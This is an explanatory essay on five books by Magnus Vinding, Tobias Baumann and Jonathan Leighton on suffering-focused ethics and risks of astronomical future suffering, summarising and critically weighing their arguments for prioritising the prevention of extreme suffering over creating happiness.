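# Books of the early 2020s on preventing futures of extreme suffering

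## What are these books, and what problem do they address?

Between 2020 and early 2023 Magnus Vinding, Tobias Baumann and Jonathan Leighton published five books on preventing extreme suffering. All three work in or near effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible. The two main books are Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), which defends a set of moral views, and Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), the first book-length introduction to futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale. Vinding's *Reasoned Politics* and *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (both 2022) and Leighton's *The Tango of Ethics* (2023) add arguments and some political proposals.

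Vinding uses "suffering" to mean an overall bad feeling at a given moment, so a touch of sorrow in an experience that is pleasant overall does not count. Extreme suffering, of which torture is the clearest example, is suffering so intense that the sufferer finds it unbearable and thinks no good could outweigh it.

### The basic ideas

Longtermism, a current within effective altruism, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. A longtermist might fund work that makes nuclear war slightly less likely before funding a clinic, because far more people could live in the future than are alive now. Longtermists have written a great deal about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide tyranny that never ended.

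A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk that the future contains suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. Factory farming repeated across thousands of planets would be an example. The Alignment Forum's entry *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* classes s-risks as existential risks under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition, because they threaten to curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth. But a future could contain astronomical suffering without being an existential catastrophe. If it held 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ miserable ones, only one being in ten billion would be miserable, and humanity might well have fulfilled its potential, yet the miserable would outnumber today's human population about a thousand trillion times over. In the review *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, Mat Rozas (2023) explains that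 Baumann also distinguishes s-risks from dystopias, because a dystopia such as Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* need not contain astronomical amounts of suffering.

Numbers of this size come from estimates of how much life the universe could support. Vinding cites Bostrom's lower bound of 10³⁴ human life-years for biological people, and a figure of 10⁶⁰ if other materials, such as computer hardware, can also sustain human consciousness. He imagines a population of 10³² people, of whom 99.999999 per cent live extremely happy lives and the remaining 10²⁴ live lives full of extreme suffering. He asks whether the happiness of the majority can justify creating the whole population.

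Classical utilitarianism says we should maximise happiness minus suffering, weighing the two symmetrically, so it implies that great enough happiness can outweigh suffering. Negative utilitarianism implies that it cannot, because on this view we should minimise suffering, and creating happiness has no weight of its own. Suppose we could either throw a party for a contented village or buy painkillers for one villager in agony. A classical utilitarian would compare the joy with the pain, while a negative utilitarian would buy the painkillers however good the party would be.

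Suffering-focused ethics is the wider family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Brian Tomasik, an essayist on the subject, coined the term. The family includes negative utilitarianism, but also views that value keeping promises, respecting rights and enjoying life while still putting the relief of suffering first. In a general introduction to these views, Knutsson and Vinding note that the main concern is usually severe suffering rather than discomfort.

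Reasoning about the far future also relies on expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. A one-in-ten chance of sparing 1,000 people a painful disease has an expected value of 100 people spared, which beats the certainty of sparing 50. With astronomical populations, tiny effects start to look large. Vinding points out that a hundred-dollar donation would prevent a full human lifetime of extreme suffering if it reduced the total in a vast future population by perhaps one part in 10²⁴. He calls it "unclear yet not far-fetched" that the money could do so. The arithmetic shows how small an effect would be enough, but it gives no reason to think that a donor today can foresee even whether the effect would be good or bad. A donation that backfired by the same tiny fraction would add a lifetime of extreme suffering.

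### What existed before 2020

The ideas were already in circulation. The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld had defended a duty to relieve suffering, alongside other duties, in his academic book *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999). Tomasik argued in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) that space colonisation would more likely increase total suffering than decrease it. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor objected in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) that discussions of humanity's future tend to consider only extinction and utopia. Baumann wrote a short online introduction to s-risks in 2017, and Vinding gave two chapters of *Effective Altruism* (2018) to suffering-focused views. But nobody had gathered the many moral arguments in one place, and nobody had written a book on s-risks.

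### The authors and their organisation

In 2020 Vinding and Baumann founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, a small non-profit think tank. Vinding has a degree in mathematics from the University of Copenhagen. Baumann studied mathematics, computer science and physics at Ulm University, worked as a trader at Jane Street Capital, and then did research at University College London on how artificial learners can come to cooperate. Tomasik advises the Center. Leighton, who is not part of the Center, trained as a molecular biologist and founded the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, which campaigns, among other things, for better access to effective medication for people with terminal cancer or cluster headaches.

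The Center for Reducing Suffering sets out its reasoning in four steps in *About us*. First, suffering matters equally whoever experiences it, including wild animals, invertebrates and artificial beings if they turn out to be sentient (able to feel). Second, it matters equally whenever it occurs. Third, in expectation, the vast majority of sentient beings will live in the long-term future. Fourth, anyone who wants to reduce as much suffering as possible in expectation should therefore make s-risks a top priority. This conclusion doesn't follow from the first three steps alone, because it also depends on how likely such futures are and whether people can do anything about them now. The Center judges that s-risks are likely enough to support this conclusion, given their scale and severity, and that few people work on them. It admits great uncertainty about what to do, calls for much more research,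 and warns that careless efforts could cause more harm than they prevent.

### The five books

Vinding published his three books under the imprint Ratio Ethica, and Apple Books lists him as the publisher of *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020). Baumann also published independently, and only Leighton used an outside press. Self-publication let Vinding and Baumann give their books away, but it meant they went without the independent refereeing that an academic press would normally arrange.

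| Book | Date | Publisher | Length | Free editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinding, *Suffering-Focused Ethics* | May 2020 | Ratio Ethica | 297 pages | PDF |
| Vinding, *Reasoned Politics* | February 2022 | Ratio Ethica | about 285 pages before the bibliography | PDF and e-book |
| Baumann, *Avoiding the Worst* | October 2022 | the author | 105 pages | PDF, e-book, audiobook, some printed copies |
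| Vinding, *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* | December 2022 | Ratio Ethica | 34 essays, 298 pages as an e-book | PDF and e-book |
| Leighton, *The Tango of Ethics* | January 2023 | Imprint Academic | 240 pages | none; on sale in paperback and as an e-book |

*Suffering-Focused Ethics* has two parts. The first, with eight chapters and about 170 pages, makes the moral case and answers objections. The second covers how best to reduce suffering in practice, with chapters on uncertainty, cooperation with people who hold other values, non-human animals, donations and research. Vinding's central claim is that reducing suffering should have a foremost priority in practice. He also defends stronger views, on which we should minimise extreme suffering in particular. These imply the central claim, but a reader can accept that claim without them and still make use of the second part.

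*Avoiding the Worst* is much shorter, at two hours and forty minutes as an audiobook. Its eleven chapters cover what s-risks are, whether to focus on them, and how to reduce them. The two main books concentrate on different topics, as Vinding spends only nine pages on s-risks and Baumann spends only one chapter on why suffering should come first.

In *Reasoned Politics* (2022), Vinding asks politicians and voters to decide first which values policy should serve, and then which policies the evidence favours. He chooses reducing suffering as the value and discusses liberty, equality, justice, democracy and the treatment of non-human beings, ending with the manifesto of an imaginary party, the Alliance of Reason and Compassion. He does not expect most people to change their approach to politics soon, and places his hopes in communities that already reward open-minded reflection. *Compassionate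 Purpose* (2026), on personal life, completes the series that his books of 2020 and early 2022 began.

The *Essays* cover moral theory and practical strategy, and the Center suggests reading *Suffering-Focused Ethics* first. Leighton wrote *The Tango of Ethics* partly to challenge ideas about value he had found among effective altruists. Over fourteen chapters, he develops a form of negative utilitarianism he calls "xNU+", which is meant to accommodate both the ordinary person's wish to live and thrive and the detached reasoner's wish to prevent unbearable suffering.

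### What Baumann assumes and what Vinding argues

Baumann wrote for longtermist effective altruists. In *New book on s-risks* (2022), his announcement of the book, he said that their community had somewhat neglected s-risks and lacked a single comprehensive introduction to them. He starts from impartiality, the view that suffering matters equally no matter who experiences it or when. He doesn't argue for this view because others have done so elsewhere.

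In Sentientism's interview *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*, Baumann asked why the suffering of someone in 2500 should matter more or less than that of someone in 2000. He accepted giving future suffering less weight because future beings may never exist, but not because of the date itself. He admitted that he is not really indifferent between his own well-being and that of a random wild animal, but called impartiality the right aspiration. He also does not hold that only suffering matters.

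How much these assumptions matter depends on how far a reader departs from them. Counting a distant stranger as a tenth of a neighbour hardly changes the result when there may be 10²⁴ strangers. But discounting suffering by one per cent for every year of delay changes it completely, because over 10,000 years that rate shrinks any quantity by a factor of more than 10⁴³. Refusing to count artificial minds would also exclude many of the beings whose suffering Baumann wants to prevent.

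Vinding tries to persuade readers who do not yet share his values. He opens with a house in which someone is enduring torturous suffering that a passer-by could relieve at no risk. Hardly anyone would think the passer-by had something more important to do, and Vinding asks why relieving the suffering should stop being the priority when the victim is far away. He then imagines someone being offered a hundred dollars on condition that a stranger is tortured for an hour. Few people would defend accepting the offer. Yet many would keep a hundred dollars that could prevent an hour of torture, although the result is practically the same, since they have a hundred dollars more and someone is tortured for an hour. Vinding blames omission bias, the habit of judging harms we allow more leniently than harms we cause. Readers who think causing harm really is worse than allowing it will not accept that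 this is a bias, but he addresses the point mainly to people who aim to bring about the best outcomes.

Vinding used to be a classical utilitarian who focused mostly on happiness and rejected suffering-focused arguments out of hand. Classical utilitarianism approves in theory of torturing one person if others gain enough happiness from it, and he used to dismiss this by saying that such an act would never be the best option in practice. He now calls that reply a cop-out. The theory still approves of the torture, and he argues that in practice many classical utilitarians would put increasing future happiness ahead of preventing future torment. He says he held his old view mainly because he avoided the subject and gave almost no thought to how bad suffering can get.

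He also had an argument, which he reconstructs in *Why I Used to Consider the Absence of Sentience Tragic*. He reasoned that death is bad and results in less sentient life, as does failing to create a happy person. To be consistent, he concluded that an empty universe is a tragedy and that not creating a large, happy population is in some ways morally equivalent to genocide. He now thinks he was mistaken about why death is bad. Death involves suffering, frustrated preferences and unfinished projects, and a person who never exists has none of these. Sleep interrupts sentience every night, yet we rarely think that interruption is bad.

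This answer removes one reason for thinking that we must create happy beings, but it does not yet give a reason to put suffering first. It also leaves out a familiar rival explanation, that death is bad because it takes good years away from someone. Even that explanation would not restore his old conclusion by itself, since a being who is never created does not lose any years.

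## Why do the books put preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness?

Vinding begins his case for putting suffering first with a pair of claims that philosophers call the population asymmetry. We seem to have a strong reason not to create miserable people, but perhaps no strong reason to create happy ones, if nobody loses anything when a happy person never comes into existence. Vinding quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

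### Creating happy lives and miserable lives

Vinding borrows a thought experiment from Lukas Gloor and the philosopher Adriano Mannino. On one planet, 1,000 beings live in misery, and we could give them the means to live happily. Another planet is empty, and we could create a million happy beings there. If we only had time to fly to one planet, many people would choose to help the 1,000 beings in misery.

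That might show only that we favour beings who already exist, so Gloor and Mannino reverse the case. They expect that most people would rather see 1,000 happy beings become miserable than see a million miserable beings added to the world. Favouring existing beings cannot by itself explain both answers. If a happy life counts as +1 and a miserable life as −1, moving 1,000 existing beings from one state to the other makes a difference of 2,000. If the value of every life that doesn't exist yet is multiplied by some fraction *d*, the million new lives count for 1,000,000 × *d*. The first answer then requires *d* to be below 1/500, and the second requires it to be above 1/500.

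A reader can still reconcile the two answers without accepting Narveson's neutrality. If a miserable life counts as −10, the difference for the existing beings rises to 11,000, and any *d* between 0.0011 and 0.011 fits both answers. On this reading, misery is much worse than happiness is good, but a new happy life still has some value. That gives suffering extra weight but leaves open whether a very large happy population could make up for some misery.

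Mannino argues that happy and miserable lives differ in this way because creating a miserable being leaves somebody with a problem, while failing to create a happy one does not. Vinding also uses this explanation. It is better than the one given by the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses it. This seems inconsistent, because if an absent pleasure is not bad when nobody misses it, an absent pain should not be good when nobody feels relieved.

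A critic can reply that the happy being, once created, would have something to be glad about, and ask why only problems count. Vinding's answer assumes that ethics is about solving the world's problems, a view he again takes from Gloor and Mannino. People who think ethics is also about bringing good things into the world will find little reason in his argument to adopt that view.

There is also the practical difficulty that nearly every happy life contains some suffering. If that suffering is a reason against creating the life, and the happiness is no reason for it, we should never create anyone. Benatar accepts that conclusion, but Vinding says his readers need not. They could, for instance, hold that a person's happiness can make up for the suffering in their own life, but that any surplus is no reason to create that life.

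Knutsson and Vinding point out that denying value to the creation of extra happy beings does not directly imply a focus on suffering. It must be combined with the other half of the asymmetry, the strong reason to prevent miserable lives. Someone who accepts both could conclude that most of their effort should go into preventing future suffering, because so many beings may exist later. They could conclude this even if they weigh happiness and suffering equally for people alive today and discount future suffering considerably.

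### Is happiness only the absence of suffering?

Vinding's second chapter offers a reason why happiness might matter less. According to a view Gloor calls tranquilism, an experience is bad to the extent that it contains a craving for change, and one without any such craving is as good as an experience can be. Euphoria, quiet contentment and nonexistence therefore all have the same value. Vinding finds closely related views in Epicurus, in some forms of Buddhism and in Arthur Schopenhauer, who held that satisfaction is only ever release from a pain or a want. Gloor applies tranquilism only to experiences, so a tranquilist may also value virtue or achievement.

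Vinding calls this family of views "anti-hurt" and separates two versions. The pure version has a scale of value that runs from terrible up to zero, with nothing above zero. The impure version, which he attributes to the philosophers David Pearce and Clark Wolf, gives happiness positive value but holds that any improvement below zero matters more than every improvement above it. He suggests representing this with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include quantities greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If happy states have values of that size, one can be better than another, but none can make up for even the slightest suffering.

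Vinding addresses the objection that people seek pleasure and put up with pain to get it. He argues that tight shoes, thirst, boredom and other small discomforts are so constant in ordinary life that we mistake them for a neutral state, and that pleasure briefly masks them. When we visit a friend we have been missing, for example, we mostly relieve the longing. He cites *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, a review by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, which found that people have many more techniques for escaping bad moods than for bringing on good ones.

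The finding shows that we often act to escape discomfort, but not that we always do. And if the only evidence of a hidden discomfort is that someone sought pleasure, no behaviour could count against the idea that we are always escaping discomfort.

Vinding also supplies evidence against the stronger claim that happiness is the absence of suffering. Later in the book he cites the philosopher Adam Shriver, who concludes from neuroscience that pleasure and pain are different types of experience, not two ends of one scale. Vinding uses this to argue that we cannot assume pleasure cancels pain. But if Shriver is right, a happy person also has something that someone who is only free of suffering lacks. Vinding distinguishes the claim that happiness is the absence of suffering from the claim that its value lies in that absence, and only the second is compatible with Shriver's conclusion.

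He answers the complaint that euphoria is surely better than contentment by asking who could tell a perfectly contented person that they ought to want more. Gloor adds that our best moments often seem precious because of an achievement or insight that comes with them, and that most people would feel less sure about the same bliss if a machine produced it. This weakens the complaint without removing it, because someone who has never heard music may not miss it, but it could still make their life better.

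Many readers find this view bleak. Vinding answers that bleakness is no evidence against a view, and that this one is cheerful in a way, because it implies that everything in the world that isn't suffering is already fine. Leighton instead includes both the intuitive wish to thrive and the detached reasoner's concern with unbearable suffering in his ethics, so he does not need to show that people who love their lives are only fleeing discomfort. But he does have to explain what to do when the two standpoints conflict.

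### Happiness at somebody else's expense

Even readers who value happiness highly may object to making one person suffer for the happiness of others. Vinding imagines a televised torture that billions of people enjoy watching. If enough happiness can always outweigh suffering, then with a large enough audience we would have a duty to torture the victim, and he expects readers to find this abhorrent.

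The case also involves sadism and a victim who has not consented, so our reaction might have nothing to do with happiness or suffering. Vinding therefore changes the purpose of the torture, so that torturing one person would save a whole crowd from even worse torture. Many people would still hesitate, but the act now seems far easier to defend, even though the victim still hasn't consented. Vinding also varies a case by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a "utility monster" gains enormous happiness from other people's suffering. In Vinding's version, the creature suffers more whenever people who are already well off enjoy themselves. We would not make people suffer to please the first monster, but we might well ask people to give up some fun to spare the second.

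Watching torture on television is a trivial pleasure, so these cases leave open whether better kinds of happiness could justify some suffering. Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) is a harder test because the people of Omelas lead happy and meaningful lives while one child lives in filth in a locked basement room. Vinding asks whether we would create such a city. He says no and thinks many others would agree, although he admits that some people will call the child's suffering a worthy sacrifice.

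Someone can reject the Omelas bargain and still accept pain for the sake of their own happiness. Vinding distinguishes trading suffering for happiness within one life from trading one person's suffering for another's happiness, and notes that several philosophers allow only the first. A climber who chooses a freezing night for the view from the summit gets the benefit herself, while the people who suffer in Vinding's imagined population of 10³² get nothing in return.

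Vinding supports the point with two principles from other philosophers. Derek Parfit held that benefits to a person who is already well off cannot compensate for burdens on somebody else, and called this "clearly true". Seana Shiffrin argues that we may harm someone without their consent to spare them a greater harm, but not to give them a pure benefit. In *Short Review on Part I*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader complained that many of the book's arguments consist of some philosopher's opinion without enough reasons for it. The complaint is fair here, since the passage leaves readers to judge the two principles for themselves. Vinding notes that Parfit also believed that the good lives of some people could compensate for some bad lives of others, and that he never explained how the two beliefs fit together. Parfit may therefore have been less sure of his principle than "clearly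 true" suggests.

Both principles seem to forbid too much. A city that holds a fireworks display knows the noise will badly frighten a few residents, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes the display wrong. Vinding says it is far from clear that we may impose even mild suffering, such as a pinprick that makes someone feel slightly bad overall, to give pleasure to people who are already fine. But he concedes that his claim becomes more plausible as the suffering gets worse. His argument is therefore strongest against torment and needs further support to rule out small harms.

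### Diminishing returns

Some good things add less value the more of them there are. In Vinding's examples, the hundredth run of 100 metres in under ten seconds added less than the first, and a twentieth indistinguishable *Mona Lisa* is worth less than the original. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has argued that one more well-off person likewise improves a small world more than a large one. Few people would say this about misery. Parfit wrote that an extra person in extreme agony is always just as bad, however many others are in the same state.

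If both claims are right, the size of a population can change whether it is good overall. Suppose, for illustration, that *n* happy lives are worth √*n*, that *n* miserable lives are worth −*n*, and that one person in every hundred is miserable, whatever the population's size. A population of 100 is then worth about +9, a population of 10,000 just below zero, and a population of a million about −9,000. Vinding concludes that avoiding a large civilisation full of suffering could be far more important than creating a large utopia, even if happiness and suffering matter equally in small amounts.

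Under this argument, a happy life adds less value if strangers elsewhere are also happy, which is odd because the millionth happy person enjoys life as much as the first. On the illustrative numbers, two populations of 5,000 that have never heard of each other are each worth about +20, but together they are worth less than zero. Vinding does not discuss this problem. He claims only that diminishing returns are more plausible for happiness than for suffering, and a reader who rejects diminishing returns for both has no reason from this argument to put suffering first.

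The chapter on diminishing returns also draws on moral theories that do not start from suffering. Prioritarians hold that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is. The philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. Vinding extends the question to all sentient beings and argues that anyone who might turn out to be a torture victim would want strong protection against torture. But a prioritarian can still value creating happy people, and someone in Rawls's position might accept a tiny risk of torment for a very good chance of a wonderful life. Vinding asks anyone tempted by that gamble to imagine, before deciding, all the world's moments of experience passing by in one long line, starting with the worst.

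He believes that so many arguments, each plausible on its own, strengthen one another. Some of them are less independent than they look, since he suggests in a note that an anti-hurt view may underlie many of the asymmetries in his first chapter. A reader who rejects that view has less reason to be persuaded by the number of arguments.

### Reasons for people who weigh both equally

Classical utilitarians reject most of these arguments, but Vinding offers them some reasons they can accept. One is that the worst suffering seems to be more bad than the greatest happiness is good. Many people would refuse ten years of the greatest possible bliss if they had to endure the worst possible suffering for any length of time in return. Vinding thinks those who would accept a full day of it are among the most willing, and even they ask for 3,650 days of bliss for one day of agony. These answers are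 guesses. Vinding stresses that the people giving them have never experienced the worst suffering, but they have never experienced the greatest bliss either.

Suffering is also easier to cause than happiness. One fall can leave a person in pain for life, but no single event can guarantee lasting joy, and people get used to pleasures much more than to torture. Toby Ord, a philosopher who rejects negative utilitarianism, agrees that focusing on reducing suffering seems to do more good by classical utilitarian standards than dividing our efforts equally between reducing suffering and increasing happiness.

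These are facts about the minds that evolution has produced so far, and future technology might create far greater happiness. Vinding replies that technology might also create worse suffering, and that nobody urgently needs the happiness they lack, however great it could be. A classical utilitarian can accept the first reply but not the second, because it assumes the disputed asymmetry between suffering and happiness.

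Baumann relies more on this practical kind of argument. According to Rozas, he argues in *Avoiding the Worst* that total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of happiness minus suffering, also have reason to care about s-risks. He had set out the reasoning in an earlier essay, *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (Baumann, 2020), which separated the moral question of how much suffering matters from the empirical question of how effectively we can reduce it. He argued there that if a huge catastrophe is likely, people with many different values should work to prevent it. He added that a longtermist could have enough reason to focus on s-risks if they accept the population asymmetry, or merely find it the most credible view about creating people.

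He also warns that asking only whether the future will contain more happiness than suffering leads people to focus on preventing extinction. We should also ask what extra effort would achieve. Suppose a wonderful future is worth +100, a terrible one −100 and an empty one zero. A donor could raise the chance of the wonderful future by 1 in 10,000 or lower the chance of the terrible one by 2 in 10,000, with an empty future as the alternative in both cases. The first option gains 0.01 and the second 0.02, so someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally should choose the second, even if they expect the future to go well.

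It is uncertain whether real choices look like this. Baumann lists reasons for optimism: technology should make it easier to get what we want without causing suffering, few people want to do harm for its own sake, and the world has improved by many measures. But he also points to the rapid growth of factory farming, which he sees as a possible model for the mistreatment of sentient machines. He endorses a moderate focus on suffering and calls the case for it plausible but not unassailable. A utilitarian who thinks extinction is easier to prevent than extreme suffering could follow his method and still work on preventing extinction.

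### Why biases might hide the importance of suffering

Vinding thinks his readers have psychological reasons to resist putting the prevention of suffering first. He argues that people can be biased about values as well as facts, because those who dismiss a view they would accept after proper reflection are biased by their own standards. What torture feels like is also a matter of fact, and someone who gets it wrong will probably misjudge how much torture matters.

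Thinking about extreme suffering is painful, so we avoid it. In *States of Denial*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen describes how individuals and societies suppress their knowledge of atrocities. Wishful thinking then makes us more likely to believe that something must make up for the horror. When we try to imagine other people's pain, we tend to underestimate it, which psychologists call the empathy gap. Vinding cites a study in which people who had not experienced social exclusion underestimated how much it hurt those who had, and research suggesting that doctors routinely underestimate their patients' pain.

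We may even misjudge our own suffering. Bad feelings fade from memory faster than good ones, and people report higher well-being when they rate their lives as a whole than when researchers add up their daily states. In a pilot study by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, students received signals on their phones at random times and said whether they would relive the moment just before. On average, they said no 72 per cent of the time. Metzinger admits that the result cannot count as significant, and a student might not want to relive a moment that was merely dull.

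We also respond poorly to large numbers of victims. The psychologist Paul Slovic found that people may care less about an atrocity the more victims it has. People also feel more compelled to help ten victims out of twenty than ten out of a hundred. Some reactions make things worse for the victims. In a 1966 experiment, observers who watched an actor pretend to receive painful electric shocks thought less of the apparent victim when they could do nothing to stop it. The experimenters suggested that this helped the observers keep believing in a just world. Vinding adds that evolution has given us a drive to stay alive almost no matter what, which Metzinger calls existence bias, and that we like to present ourselves as happy and successful.

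The same list includes omission bias, which Vinding illustrates with the hundred-dollar case, where people would refuse the offer but keep their own hundred dollars. He suspects that we mainly fear blame, because others judge us more harshly for what we do than for what we fail to do. Losing a hundred dollars does hurt a little more than gaining it helps, but he rejects this as the explanation because the offer would be just as unacceptable if we had a hundred dollars less to begin with. People also value things more once they own them, which he thinks explains our reaction without justifying it.

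The case compares acting with failing to act, and we learn little about happiness from it. Suppose instead that the hundred dollars would give an hour of ecstasy to a stranger who is already doing well. Keeping the money now seems ordinary, even to someone convinced that they should pay to prevent the torture. A classical utilitarian can explain this by saying that an hour of the worst torture is far more intense than an hour of the greatest ecstasy, but anyone who says this has accepted a practical reason to deal with torture first.

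### Do the biases work in both directions?

*Short Review on Part I*, a reader's forum post, calls many of the biases unpersuasive and objects that some of them could equally count against suffering-focused ethics. The objection is right for several of them. Someone who cannot feel the difference between a thousand tortured people and a million cannot feel it for happy people either. Someone in an ordinary mood may imagine extreme bliss as poorly as agony. These failings make us care too little about large numbers and distant futures, but they do not make us favour happiness over suffering.

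Other biases on the list do lead people to give suffering too little weight. People may avoid thinking about extreme suffering because the thought is unbearable, but nobody avoids thinking about bliss for that reason. Wishful thinking has the same effect, since hardly anyone hopes that extreme suffering will turn out to outweigh everything else.

Vinding replied to the reviewer that he should have made the chapter's purpose clearer. He explained that most of the biases stop people from giving suffering the priority their existing values require, and that a classical utilitarian could accept that nearly all of them are biases. This makes the chapter easier to defend. A utilitarian who learns that she has been underestimating agony should put more effort into relieving it, but on this reading the biases give her no reason to think she is wrong about the value of creating happy people.

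The reviewer also thought the book lacked a proper comparison with biases that lead people to give suffering too much weight. Vinding does devote a few pages to these. He accepts that people surrounded by others who prioritise suffering may look only for evidence that supports their view, and that depression can make people too pessimistic. He considers both less common than their opposites. That is probably true of the general public, but it may not be true of the small circle of people who write books on reducing suffering.

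Vinding rejects the idea that a negativity bias makes us exaggerate how bad suffering is. Baumeister's review found that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones, and Vinding takes this to show that bad experiences really are worse. But the same review found that people also process bad information more thoroughly than good information. This extra attention could lead someone to overrate how common or important suffering is, regardless of how it feels.

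Baumann's 2020 essay is more even-handed. He agrees that wishful thinking may lead people to dismiss s-risks, but thinks it unclear whether optimism or pessimism distorts our judgement more overall. He adds that people may overestimate their control over the distant future and tend to treat plausible assumptions as certain. But if an argument needs five independent assumptions, each 80 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 per cent.

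## Can any amount of good outweigh the most extreme suffering?

We usually let the person who suffered judge whether it was worth it, as when a marathon runner says that the joy of finishing made up for the pain. A much stronger claim is that enough happiness could make up for any suffering, however terrible. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding points out that this is a separate assumption from classical utilitarianism, though many people think the theory implies it. Someone can want the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering without believing that happiness can make up for every agony. As far as he knows, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who developed the theory, never argued for the assumption.

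He wrote that essay as a chapter of *Effective Altruism* (2018) and expanded it for *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, where he argues that the assumption is false.

### The principle of sympathy for intense suffering

Nothing we know about the universe guarantees that good things can make up for the worst suffering, or rules it out, so Vinding turns to the experiences themselves. Some people in agony judge that no pleasure could make up for what they are feeling. We can also imagine someone whose bliss is so great that they judge it enough to make up for the worst agony. If we treat each person as the authority on their own experience, as we did with the runner, we have to accept two judgements that cannot both be true.

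Vinding settles the conflict by siding with whoever is worst off, and calls this the principle of sympathy for intense suffering. It applies when the sufferer finds the suffering unbearable, meaning they cannot consent to it however hard they try, and also judges, even if only briefly, that no positive good could outweigh it. Under this principle, preventing such suffering should come before everything else. Vinding calls this suffering "unendurable", and calls intense suffering that the sufferer can still consent to "endurable". Animals cannot make the judgement, so he also counts animal suffering that feels about as intense as the suffering people judge in this way.

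Siding with the blissful person would let people declare that their own happiness justifies someone else's torment, which Vinding finds profoundly unsympathetic. He also doubts that such bliss exists, and doubts even more that anyone would stand by this judgement once the bliss had passed.

But comparing agony with happiness takes knowledge of both. A person in agony knows how terrible it is but has lost touch with what the best happiness feels like, just as a blissful person has lost touch with agony. The testimony of people in agony is therefore strong evidence that their suffering is unbearable, but weaker evidence that nothing could make up for it.

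Dax Cowart's case partly answers this worry. In 1973, when Cowart was 25, a propane explosion killed his father and burned away much of Cowart's hands, eyes and ears. He repeatedly said he wanted to die, but doctors treated him against his will for 14 months, which was about as torturous as the explosion. He later successfully sued the oil company, earned a law degree, married, and described his life as happy, with "some very, very good experiences". He still wished he had died instead of being treated, and thought no happiness could compensate for it. Vinding describes his principle as essentially a refusal to tell people like Cowart that they are wrong.

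Cowart had lived through both the agony and the happiness he was comparing, and he judged while his life was good, so his judgement is much better evidence than one made in agony. But he was judging his own life, and he may also have been objecting to the doctors who overrode him, who could have wronged him even if his later happiness did make up for the pain. Another survivor might say that the years since were worth it. Under the principle, what that survivor thought at the worst moment would still override what they think now, because a brief moment is enough to meet the second condition. Vinding thus treats the years Cowart stood by his judgement as a point in its favour, but does not require other sufferers to stand by theirs.

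Vinding argues that common sense also favours the worst off when several people are involved. He imagines two children at a roller coaster, one who would love the ride and one who would find it very unpleasant. Either both must ride or neither can, and both will be perfectly fine if they stay on the ground. He thinks most people would keep them on the ground, and arguably would do so even if many more children would love the ride and only one would hate it. A horrible few minutes on a roller coaster is nowhere near extreme suffering, so he concludes that sufferers deserve even stronger priority when their suffering is extreme. A reader can agree and still think that enough happy children could outweigh one child's extreme suffering, and that stronger priority only raises the number needed.

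In his 2022 essays, Vinding replies that people who believe good can outweigh suffering should explain what outweighing means. A torture victim gets nothing from a crowd's pleasure, so it is unclear in what sense the pleasure makes up for the torture. He adds that everyone already ranks some suffering above other suffering, as nurses do when they treat the worst injuries first, but that ranking happiness against suffering is a further and more controversial step. Everyone does accept the nurses' ranking, but his own principle ranks one person's agony above any number of lesser pains, which nurses never have to do.

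### Saving a loved one, and a split second of agony

The objection that Vinding finds strongest at first sight is that keeping the person we love most alive would surely be worth one instance of even the worst suffering. If we would be saving her from agony, he replies, there is agony on both sides, and the case can't show whether anything else outweighs it. He therefore asks us to suppose that she will either die painlessly, with nobody suffering as a result, or live on only if someone endures unbearable suffering.

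Many people would accept a stranger's extreme suffering to save a loved one from a painless death. Vinding attributes this to partiality, since suffering is equally bad whoever feels it, and says we may as well suppose that the loved one suffers instead, so terribly that at the time she would rather die than continue. He finds it clear that the painless death is better, and concludes that this objection to his principle is actually one of the strongest arguments for it.

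However, replacing the stranger with a loved one also changes who benefits. The stranger would get nothing in return for the suffering, while the loved one would get the rest of her life. Someone might refuse to make a stranger suffer but still let a friend choose a dreadful operation without anaesthetic to gain another forty years, and the friend might always be grateful. Vinding's version therefore tests whether the loved one's judgement at her worst moment should override what she thinks at every other time, and a reader who says it should not is not being partial.

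He also considers whether a split second of unendurable suffering could be worse than endurable suffering that goes on and on. He says that in theory it could, though he admits this is counterintuitive. His reason is that people in unendurable suffering judge that nothing could outweigh it, while people in endurable suffering do not. But the second condition of his principle is only about positive goods. A man who judges that no pleasure could make up for his agony has not judged whether it is worse than a billion other people's toothaches. Putting his agony ahead of all milder suffering needs a separate argument.

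Vinding suspects our intuitions about very short agonies are unreliable. We feel we could put up with anything for a second, but suffering we could put up with would not be unbearable. He suggests multiplying every duration in the comparison by a billion, so that the second of agony lasts more than 30 years, and then comparing again. This makes the agony easier to take seriously, but the milder suffering also becomes a billion times longer, and we cannot imagine that either. Mayerfeld offers a less extreme position, in which suffering takes priority over everything else only when it passes a certain intensity and lasts long enough.

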